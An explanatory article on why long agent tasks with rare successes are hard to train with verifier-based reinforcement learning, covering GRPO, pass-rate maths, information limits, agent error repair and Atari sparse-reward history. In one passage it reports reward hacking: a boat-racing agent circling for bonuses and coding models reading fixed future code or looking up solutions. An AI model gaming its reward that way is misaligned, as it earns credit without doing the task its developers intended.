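# Long agent tasks that rarely succeed: how far they limit training against automatic checks

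## Why does an automatic check not guarantee that a task can be learned?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Since 2022 AI developers have used these methods at scale on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text and computer code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At first the reward came mostly from people's preferences between answers. In 2025 developers added a stage in which a program checks the work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the new major stage in building a language model in his review of that year, excerpted in Willison (2025).

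The checking program is called a verifier. It may be a test suite for code, an answer key for a maths problem, or a proof checker for a theorem. Verifier-driven training, also called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), is reinforcement learning in which the verifier's result is the reward. Its first large applications were mathematics and programming, where checks are plentiful. This training can reward only successes that the model has actually produced, and on a task that takes a skilled person several days, the model may produce none. This is a problem for the forecasting rule, suggested by those first applications, that AI will master first whatever a program can check.

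### The training loop

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as two alternating steps. First, the current model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, and the verifier scores them. Then a training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, before the model tries again. An attempt (a "rollout" in the research literature) runs from the instruction to the final result. An attempt at a maths problem is one stretch of text, while an attempt by an agent, a model that works with tools such as a browser or a command line, can take many rounds of action and response. Each agent attempt also needs its own isolated copy of the files and software, because the agent changes them as it works.

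The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average reward is 0.25. The simplest version of the algorithm subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one. It then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so the differences are 0 and the weights don't change. The model therefore learns only from tasks where some of its attempts pass and others fail.

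In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) reports that his first serious run had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 consecutive steps. The verifier worked properly, but the task was beyond the model, so every attempt scored zero. He concluded that reinforcement learning "amplifies successes. It cannot manufacture them." However, a model can still learn when many steps show no reward. In another of his runs, which trained a much larger model on hard competition maths, about 70% of steps showed none. He nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. These are one person's runs on a small budget, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it prevents learning.

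### Verifier's law

The forecasting rule got its best-known wording in July 2025 from the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from tasks whose solutions are much easier to check than to find, such as a sudoku. His law holds that the ease of training AI to solve a task, in his words, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds a prediction: AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He then breaks verifiability into five conditions:

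1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's law applies to tasks that are "possible to solve", but he does not specify for whom or by when, which matters for long tasks. A team of engineers can build a working payroll system, so the task is possible, yet a given model may fail at it ten thousand times in a row. On that reading, the law can be right that AI will eventually solve such tasks and still be a poor guide to the order in which it does so. Wei does expect that, within the next few years, AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

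The other detail is the continuous reward, which Wei concedes most benchmarks lack because an answer is either right or wrong. He suggests averaging the results over many examples, which gives a smooth measure of how well a model handles a collection of tasks. But the average doesn't rank two failed attempts at the same task, and it is zero if every attempt fails. In his showcase example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions and tests them, can look for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Every valid arrangement has a size, so even a clumsy first attempt earns a score, and a slightly tighter one earns a better score. When a program can only work or fail, the score doesn't show which failed attempt is closer to working.

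Karpathy proposed much the same rule in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what the new methods will do well, and called for an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are feasible) and rewardable (some automated process scores them). These conditions let a model practise, but they don't guarantee that any attempt will succeed.

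In computer science, the class NP formalizes the gap between checking a solution and finding one. It contains problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution given the right supporting evidence, but nobody has shown that a computer can always find such solutions quickly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) places one group of checkable tasks in this class and says that verifier-driven training exploits how clean the check is. A clean check removes noise from the reward, but it doesn't ensure that any of the model's attempts are correct.

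### A program of forty parts

Suppose a customer asks a model for a program with forty parts, and the verifier checks only whether the finished product works as a whole. This check is objective, fast and accurate, but it doesn't meet the last of Wei's conditions because it gives no credit for partial success.

The pass rate is the probability that one attempt by the current model at a given task succeeds. *F-GRPO* (2026), a study of how training treats rare correct answers, defines it for a task x as

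pass rate(x) = Pr[ o ∈ C(x) ], with o drawn from π_θ(· | x)

where o is an attempt, C(x) is the set of correct attempts, and π_θ is the model with its present weights θ. The θ is easy to overlook. It means that the pass rate belongs to a model and a task together, and moves whenever the weights do.

If the model gets each part of a forty-part program right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, the whole program works in about 1.5% of attempts. At eight times in ten, it works in about one attempt in 7,500. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a general pattern in which the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. The check gives an attempt with thirty-nine working parts a 0, the same as an empty file.

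This is a sparse reward, which stays at zero until the learner reaches a distant goal. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023) explain that such a reward gives the learner no reason to prefer one action to another. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, on which a celebrated early learning system never scored a point. A sparse reward becomes a hard-exploration problem when undirected trial and error almost never reaches the first reward. The forty-part program, with a success rate of 1.5%, has a sparse reward, but a few hundred attempts would very probably produce a success. At a success rate of one in 7,500, it is close to a hard-exploration problem unless each attempt takes very little compute.

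In practice, the lowest pass rate usable for training depends on how much a developer will pay to find successes. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These are the working preferences of a small group, not a fixed limit. Running 128 attempts at a five-minute bug fix is routine, but 128 attempts at a two-day project cost much more. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also leaves the threshold open: it defines a problem as hard when the share of successes among k attempts is no greater than some small number ε.

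Some algorithms also train the model on its many failures by penalising wrong outputs. This changes the weights, but *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* notes that penalties alone can make the model worse. There are an enormous number of ways to write a broken program, so making one of them less likely gives the model very little information about how to write a working one.

### Three obstacles that look alike

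A task may resist verifier-driven training because nobody can check the result. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Taste also makes checking difficult. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* shows formally that where acceptable answers depend on subjective disagreement, no verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. A verifier can accept several good answers, but the difficulty arises when its input lacks the information that decides between them.

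In other cases the check exists but is wrong. The model can then earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same bonus items and never finished the race. One researcher told Barber and Denain that, on coding tasks, a model may look up the solution or read later versions of the code where the bug is already fixed. The model gets plenty of reward in these cases, but for the wrong behavior, so the remedy is a better verifier.

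Rare success is different from both, because the check is sound but almost no attempt passes it. A better verifier would still give nearly every attempt a zero.

The clearest demonstration is in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, in which Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a puzzle about a star-shaped network. The model reads a list of connections and must write out the path from the centre to the tip of one arm. On stars with ten arms of ten nodes each, it never produced a correct path, and neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three methods meant to reward intermediate steps more finely or encourage more varied attempts helped. On stars with three arms of three nodes, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods learned the task. Both cases used the same model, algorithms and kind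 of check, but the puzzles differed in difficulty, and so in the initial pass rate. The experiment covers only one small model on an artificial puzzle, with at most 1,000 rounds of ordinary training, but it isolates the obstacle well.

In real projects, a run of zeros is harder to diagnose, because a trivial fault can make a task look too hard. Verma trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle and again saw every attempt fail, because a limit of 256 tokens cut each one off before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of a possible 3 or so.

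A pass rate above zero does not guarantee learning either. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a model always earns the reward if it chooses the right subtask, but still earns it half the time if it consistently chooses the opposite one. If the starting model rarely picks the right subtask, training can strengthen the wrong habit. Training therefore needs some successes to start, and enough of them must come from an approach worth reinforcing.

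### A claim about order, and the case against it

The claim to test is that verifiability predicts which tasks AI masters early only where the model already succeeds sometimes. For example, the current model might pass one task once in twenty attempts and never have passed another, though both have equally sound pass-or-fail checks. Verifiability alone gives no reason to expect AI to master one before the other, but the claim implies that it will master the first well before the second. The claim would be wrong if AI mastered long tasks with sound checks and near-zero pass rates about as quickly as short ones.

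There is a good argument that rare success does not limit training on long tasks, or at least that the limit matters little. Pass rates on long tasks rise as models improve, whether or not anyone trains on those tasks. Because the success rates of the parts multiply, raising the reliability of each part from 80% to 95% takes the pass rate of the whole forty-part program from one in 7,500 to about 13%. Better general training and practice on single parts would be enough to produce this gain, without a lucky success on the whole program.

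Some evidence suggests that a model can learn tasks it always fails at first if it also trains on easier ones. One person told Barber and Denain that a good training set might mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. Prakash and Buvanesh found that when they mixed in stars with five arms of five nodes, the same small model learned the ten-by-ten puzzle it had never solved, with no change to the algorithm. When they mixed in stars with two long arms, or with five very short ones, the model learned the easy puzzle but still could not solve the hard one. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel in a 2025 interview that each generation of Claude got further through a long Pokémon game. This anecdote is weaker evidence, because better memory tools may explain some of the improvement.

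Someone who holds the claim can accept all of this. They expect progress elsewhere to raise the pass rate on a long task until it is high enough to train on the task directly. Forecasting then requires an estimate of how long that will take, which cannot be worked out from the quality of the verifier. The disagreement is about how quickly pass rates on long tasks rise before direct training is possible.

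## How fast does the training signal vanish as tasks get longer?

### From one step to forty

Suppose that a task has n steps, that all of them have to be right, and that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

P = pⁿ

P is the pass rate of the task, and the first success takes 1/P attempts on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes this exponential fall as the textbook picture of why such tasks fail. For the forty-part program, if one attempt takes an agent eight hours, the formula gives:

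| Chance of getting one step right | Pass rate over 40 steps | Attempts per success | Agent-hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 95% | 13% | 8 | 62 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 68 | 540 |
| 80% | 0.013% | 7,500 | 60,000 |

Agent-hours measure cost rather than waiting time. A thousand copies of the agent working in parallel get through 60,000 hours of attempts in two and a half days. The chance of at least one success in 7,500 attempts is 63%, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of one has to pay for about 22,500.

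Longer tasks take more agent time per success because doubling the number of steps squares the pass rate and doubles the length of each attempt. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the pass rate falls from 13% over 40 steps to 1.7% over 80 and 0.027% over 160. If the agent keeps the same pace, the time needed for one success rises from 62 agent-hours to about 970 and then to about 117,000, so making the task four times as long multiplies that time by about 1,900.

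Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3% for training. The pass rate of a model that is 95% reliable per step falls below 2% at 77 steps, and that of a model that is 99% reliable does so at 390. So cutting the error rate fivefold allows training on tasks about five times as long.

### Groups without a success

In GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts at the same task, a group of attempts changes the weights only if some pass and others fail. Suppose the group has G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability P^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − P)^G. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

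Pr(mixed) = 1 − P^G − (1 − P)^G

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call this probability the task's signal coverage. For groups of sixteen it comes to:

| Pass rate P | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.997% | 16 |
| 13% | 89% | 18 |
| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.013% | 0.21% | 7,500 |

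At the bottom of the table, only about one group in 470 gives the model anything to learn from. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model passes 99% of the time also yields few mixed groups, but the model has little left to learn from that task.

When the success rate P is small, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is close to G × P. Doubling the group size doubles that chance but also doubles the number of attempts, so each mixed group still takes about 1/P attempts.

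The mixed groups also differ in how much training signal they provide. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) compares several measures of this signal, all of which peak at a pass rate of 50%. One measure counts the pairs made up of one success and one failure. A group of 16 attempts contains 64 such pairs if eight succeed but 15 if only one does, and all 15 include the same successful attempt.

GRPO's usual form gives that one attempt a large weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures their spread. Pu and colleagues show that a lone success among G attempts then gets a weight of √(G − 1), while each failure gets −1/√(G − 1). With sixteen attempts, those weights are +3.9 and −0.26. Most of the update then depends on one lucky attempt, including actions that didn't affect the result.

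### Why the signal is noisy

The same problem appears without grouping. Each attempt gives an estimate of how to change the weights. Let s be the change that would make the attempt more likely (the gradient of its log-probability), and let r be its reward, 1 or 0. The estimate is r × s, which is zero for a failure and s for a success.

Averaged over all attempts, the estimate is P × m, where m is the average of s among the successful ones. This is the signal. The typical size of a single estimate, its root-mean-square, is √(P × v), where v is the average squared length of s among successes. Taking that size as the noise,

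signal / noise = P|m| / √(Pv) = √P × |m| / √v ≤ √P

The last step holds because the average of a set of vectors is never longer than their root-mean-square length. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, hardly changes the result when P is small. (*SPEED-RL* (2025), a study of how to choose training tasks, defines the ratio as the square of this one, so on its definition the ratio falls in proportion to P itself.)

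Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by √N, so it is at most √(N × P). Since N × P is the expected number of successes, the quality of an update depends on how many successes it contains, regardless of the number of failures. If the pass rate falls from 13% to 0.013%, the ratio falls by a factor of 31, and a developer needs about 970 times as many attempts to make up for it.

Some algorithms change the weights even when every attempt in a group fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses one that compares each attempt with a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so a failure always counts against the actions that led to it. The paper proves that, on average, these updates raise the chance of at least one success in a group, so a group of failures can still help training.

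The theorem offers little help at very low pass rates, though. The average push towards success is still proportional to P, but every failed attempt now adds noise. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls in proportion to P, which is faster than the square root of P. If the model never succeeds, the updates contain only noise.

### How much one attempt can teach

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a further argument by measuring information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ord compares reinforcement learning (RL) with pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Each pre-training token can teach the model up to 16 bits at first, and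 Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of the training period.

A pass-or-fail attempt provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a rough minimum for the long reasoning attempts of early 2025, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that each attempt takes a million output tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the most a model can learn per unit of computing is between a thousand and a million times lower than in pre-training.

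Even one bit is generous for a hard task, because a result that was nearly certain beforehand carries almost no information. The average information in a pass-or-fail result is its entropy:

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.55 bits at 13%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.0019 bits at 0.013%. At the last rate, it takes about 525 attempts to collect one bit, or about half a billion tokens if each attempt is a million tokens long. A success at that rate provides about 13 bits, but only one attempt in 7,500 succeeds. While a model improves from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 100, it receives less than a tenth of a bit per attempt.

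Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Scores for partial success could raise the limit for long attempts. He also notes that much of what pre-training teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is worth very little.

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model sharply within a few hundred updates, even though it conveys few bits of information. This can happen if those bits are relevant to the task. The result of testing a payroll system is almost entirely about whether the model can write a working one, while most of the information in a page of text is irrelevant to that. A model that already knows programming may need only a small adjustment to succeed regularly, and a few relevant bits can be enough to find it.

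The reply explains why training against automatic checks works so well where it does, but it applies only when the model starts close to success. A few bits of information can adjust skills the model already has but can't supply a body of missing knowledge, and a model that never succeeds doesn't receive even those bits. This is one reason developers first train models on recorded agent work, a stage they call mid-training.

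### Making more attempts

Pu and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail reward is enough to train agents on long interactive tasks. They think earlier projects stopped improving because they made too few attempts per task and trained repeatedly on a small pool of tasks. With usually eight or fewer attempts per task, the hardest tasks rarely produced both passes and failures. Repeating the same tasks narrowed the range of things the model tried.

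The CANOPY method makes more attempts per task and keeps the hardest tasks in the pool. It uses each batch of attempts for a single update and penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

The main experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday applications in which an agent completes errands by writing and running Python code. Unit tests check the final state of the applications, and the agent earned a reward only if every test passed. The agent was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Training ran for 90 updates, and at each update the agent made 32 attempts at each of 90 training tasks.

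On the ordinary test set, its average pass rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5% under the same length limits. With looser limits, the untrained model reached 32.4% and the trained one 83.2%. On a harder set, which included applications absent from training, the corresponding figures were 19.7% and 66.1%.

The approach also worked on software repair. Pu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 repair tasks with 16 attempts each. Its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward was almost the same, with a small penalty for attempts that produced no usable patch.

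These results support the reply to Ord. The AppWorld run consisted of 259,200 attempts, so its pass-or-fail results contained at most 259,200 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. That was enough to raise the pass rate by more than 50 percentage points.

However, the models could already solve some tasks before training. Given four tries at each task and the looser limits, the untrained Qwen3-14B solved 59% of the ordinary test tasks at least once. Groups in which all 32 attempts failed disappeared from training within about ten updates. Some tasks were hard for the model, but the pool as a whole was within its reach, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nearly every task has a pass rate of one in thousands.

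The rule that Pu and colleagues use to choose a group size gives an idea. For a task with pass rate P and a desired chance τ of a mixed group, the rule is

G ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − P)

At a pass rate of 5%, an 80% chance of at least one success takes 32 attempts. At 0.013%, it takes about 12,100 attempts for every task at every update. If each attempt lasts eight hours, that is about 97,000 agent-hours for one task in one update. AppWorld attempts were far shorter, averaging about 43 turns and 11,000 tokens. The full run took about 2,690 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or about 37 seconds of chip time per attempt.

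It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the large groups. When Pu and colleagues cut the group from 32 attempts to 8, the final pass rate was 63.1% instead of 79.5%. But this also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter, and Pu and colleagues describe a comparison with equal sampling as the most important check still to make. At a pass rate of 5%, a thousand attempts yield about 42 mixed groups of 8 but only 25 mixed groups of 32. The larger groups may still be better because they produce steadier updates, but the experiment can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of four times as many attempts.

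Partial credit, which rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, gave 77.7%, slightly worse than the pass-or-fail reward. Each version had only one training run, so the difference may be chance. The result suggests that partial credit adds little once a model already succeeds often enough, but it doesn't show whether partial credit helps on tasks where the model almost never succeeds.

Pu and colleagues also found that faults in the simulation software mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. Before they stabilised the software, similar runs stalled near 47%. A crash that counts as a failure can erase a rare success, and a longer attempt leaves more time for a crash to happen.

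### Errors that agents notice

The calculation so far assumes that steps are independent and that one wrong step ruins the attempt. Real agents read error messages and try again. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, each step ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)r. For example, if an agent that is right 80% of the time repairs half its errors, its effective reliability is 90% and its pass rate over forty steps is 1.5% instead of 0.013%. If it repairs three quarters of them, the pass rate is 13%. The pass rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but much more slowly.

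Agents do make such repairs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies by hand the successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. Across four training settings, 39% to 44% of the successes came after the agent hit an error and fixed it.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the formula. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them separately. If errors were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. For all the models together, leaving out chains that no model passed, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Including those chains lowers the actual rate to 61%, still well above the prediction.

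Repair is only part of the explanation. The chains are also easier than their length suggests, because Wan and colleagues made few of the subtasks depend on one another, and the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that matter for it. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically made 14 calls to the service. GPT-5.5's result is what the formula gives for about six independent steps, so counting subtasks can badly overstate a task's difficulty. The benchmark doesn't show that a model could succeed as often if all twenty steps had to be right.

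Errors can also cluster in particular runs. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a loop from which it rarely recovers. For a given average reliability per step, such clustering raises the pass rate. In an extreme case, if a fifth of runs fail at every step and the rest contain no errors, the average step and the whole task both succeed 80% of the time.

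Other evidence suggests that agents repair only the errors they can see. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled to carry out long plans when no error message prompted the next action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failure on long tasks mainly to agents not seeing their first error.

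*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to annotate each run. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, long before any visible symptom. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they never removed the error. These results show that the information needed for a repair is often present but unused. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

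The step count that determines the pass rate is therefore closer to the number of steps where an error can go unnoticed. If thirty of the forty steps produce a clear error message when they fail, and the agent fixes every such error, only the other ten lower the pass rate. At 80% success on each of those, the pass rate is about 11%. If all forty can fail silently, it is again one in 7,500.

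## How long did sparse-reward games hold out, and what ended the wait?

In the 2010s, researchers who trained programs to play video games faced the same problem of small probabilities multiplying. Most games award points often, but a few have sparse rewards, and learning systems failed at those for years. The published scores show when systems failed and when they succeeded, and the papers describe how much help the successful systems had.

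### The first key

Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, became the standard example of a sparse-reward game. Its first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes what the player must do to earn any points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb one more ladder and take a golden key.

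Montezuma's Revenge entered AI research in 2013 with the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play dozens of Atari games. Two years later, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned from the screen image and score, and beat a human tester at many of the games. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of training, or about 39 days of continuous play.

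DQN estimates how many points will follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally presses a random button in case another action works better. In most Atari games, random presses soon earn a few points and the estimates improve from there, but in Montezuma's Revenge random presses almost never earn any. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product of five chances: three for the ladders, one for the rope and one for the jump over the enemy. They report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

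So the first reward was very rare but reachable. A player acting at random would get the key about 100 times in 200 million frames, which is 50 million steps if it chooses a new action every four frames, as Atari programs usually do. DQN did not play entirely at random, so its count was probably different, but even 100 keys in 50 million steps would have given it very little to learn from.

### Rewards for novelty

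The first big advance came in 2016, from paying the agent to reach unfamiliar situations. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form of these methods:

r = e + β × i

Here e is the reward from the game, i is a bonus the agent computes for itself, and β sets how much the bonus counts. The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. This fails on Atari because the exact same screen image rarely appears twice.

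Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model sees it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting N visits among n screens, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

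N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model gives it from 0.001 to 0.002, the screen counts as seen about once; if the probability rises only to 0.00101, the screen counts as seen about 100 times. Because the model treats similar screens alike, a familiar room doesn't count as new when an enemy has moved slightly. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is this count, so it is 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

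The bonus gave the agent something to learn from on the way to the key and between later rewards. Within 50 million frames, a DQN-type agent with the bonus consistently got through 15 rooms. By 100 million frames, half as many as DQN was trained on, one run consistently scored 6,600 points. The agent had no demonstration or hand-made description of the game.

Two years later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh found a bonus that was easier to compute at scale. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) used two neural networks. The first, whose random weights never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its error is larger on unfamiliar screens, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus.

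Using a random network avoids a problem with earlier agents, which earned a bonus for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. The random network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the second network can learn that output, and the bonus shrinks as the screen becomes familiar.

Burda and colleagues also let the agent count bonuses it could earn after a "game over". Otherwise the agent would have reason to avoid a risky jump into an unexplored room, because death would cut off all future bonuses. An agent trained only on the bonus, not the score, found more than half of the rooms. With the score included, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* adds that the method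 periodically finds all 24. Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of play and ten times DQN's training.

Burda and colleagues call this the first method to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the internal state of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. But *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) puts the average human score at 4,753, which the best run with pseudo-counts had already passed in 2016. An average over several runs measures a method better than its best run does, so 2018 is the safer date for beating the human average.

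### Learning backwards from one demonstration

With novelty bonuses, the agent still has to find the whole route by itself. Agents that were shown the route through demonstrations of human play got further sooner. Salimans and Chen list a 2017 demonstration-based method at 4,740 points, just short of the human average, and two from 2018 at 29,384 and 41,098. The highest-scoring of the three learned from YouTube videos of the game.

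Their own agent needed only one demonstration, which they used to choose where each attempt began. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent first practised from a moment just before the end of the recording. Once at least 20% of its attempts did as well as the demonstration from there, they moved the starting point slightly earlier. Near the first key, for example, the agent began with a single jump to make, later halfway up the ladder, and later still on the far side of the enemy.

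At each stage the agent already knows most of what follows, so it has only a short new stretch to discover. Salimans and Chen demonstrate the saving on a toy problem in which the agent walks along a cliff of N positions, and one of its two actions at each position sends it over the edge. Without help, the first success takes on the order of 2^N steps. With starts that move backwards, learning takes on the order of N² steps. For forty positions, that is roughly 1,600 instead of a trillion. (Researchers have since tried similar backward starts with language models, a subject for a later section.)

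The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected diamonds that the demonstrators had missed and used a key they hadn't known would reappear. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play. This was too much compute to repeat the run, so nobody knows how reliable the result was.

It was also fragile. A common test makes the controls "sticky", meaning that in each frame there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. This stops an agent from succeeding by memorising button presses. With sticky controls the average score fell to about 10,000, still twice the human average. Salimans and Chen could not get the full procedure to work on two other hard games, Pitfall and Gravitar. A demonstration and unlimited resets therefore greatly reduced the search, but did not guarantee that the agent could learn the rest.

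### Going back before exploring further

Go-Explore, from a team at Uber, kept the resets but dropped the human demonstration. Stanley and Clune (2018) announced it that November in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. They gave the best earlier average score on Montezuma's Revenge as 11,347, evidently leaving out methods that learn from demonstrations. They also wrote that no algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall.

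Ecoffet and colleagues blame two faults in earlier methods, which they call detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent that earns a novelty bonus may explore one corridor, use up the bonus there, and forget how to reach a second corridor it had only glimpsed. In derailment, the agent may fail to get back to a promising place because it keeps trying random actions on the way.

Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of every kind of situation it has reached and the best route to each. It picks an entry, restores the emulator to that state, tries random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens that look alike as one entry. The second phase uses the best routes to train a player that can cope with sticky controls. Ecoffet and colleagues did this with a modified version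 of Salimans and Chen's backward method, using Go-Explore's own routes instead of the human recording.

The first paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), averaged 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge without any knowledge specific to the game, and 666,474 when its archive used hand-chosen features. The 2020 version used the level and the character's room, position and keys, and averaged 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall, where the human average is 6,463, the 2020 version scored 6,954 without such features and 102,571 with them. Telling the system which details of the screen matter therefore raised its Pitfall score by far more than the gap between its score without them and the human average.

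An experiment outside Atari separates the effect of the resets from that of the bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and earned a reward only when the object was there. A standard algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames of training, and neither did a novelty bonus using the same hand-made features as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves with a fiftieth of that experience, and its second phase produced reliable behaviour in 99% of cases. Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator, but Ecoffet and colleagues show that a trained agent can also return to a chosen state on its own.

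### All of the Atari games

*Agent57* (2020), from Google DeepMind, covers the full set of 57 Atari games. The agent learned a range of strategies, from mostly seeking novelty to mostly seeking points, and a separate component learned which to use at each stage of training. It beat the human benchmark on every game without demonstrations or emulator resets. On Skiing, whose reward structure makes it notoriously hard to learn, it scored −4,203 against a human average of −4,336. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the rival result that reached this milestone alongside theirs came from easier, mostly deterministic conditions, without sticky controls.

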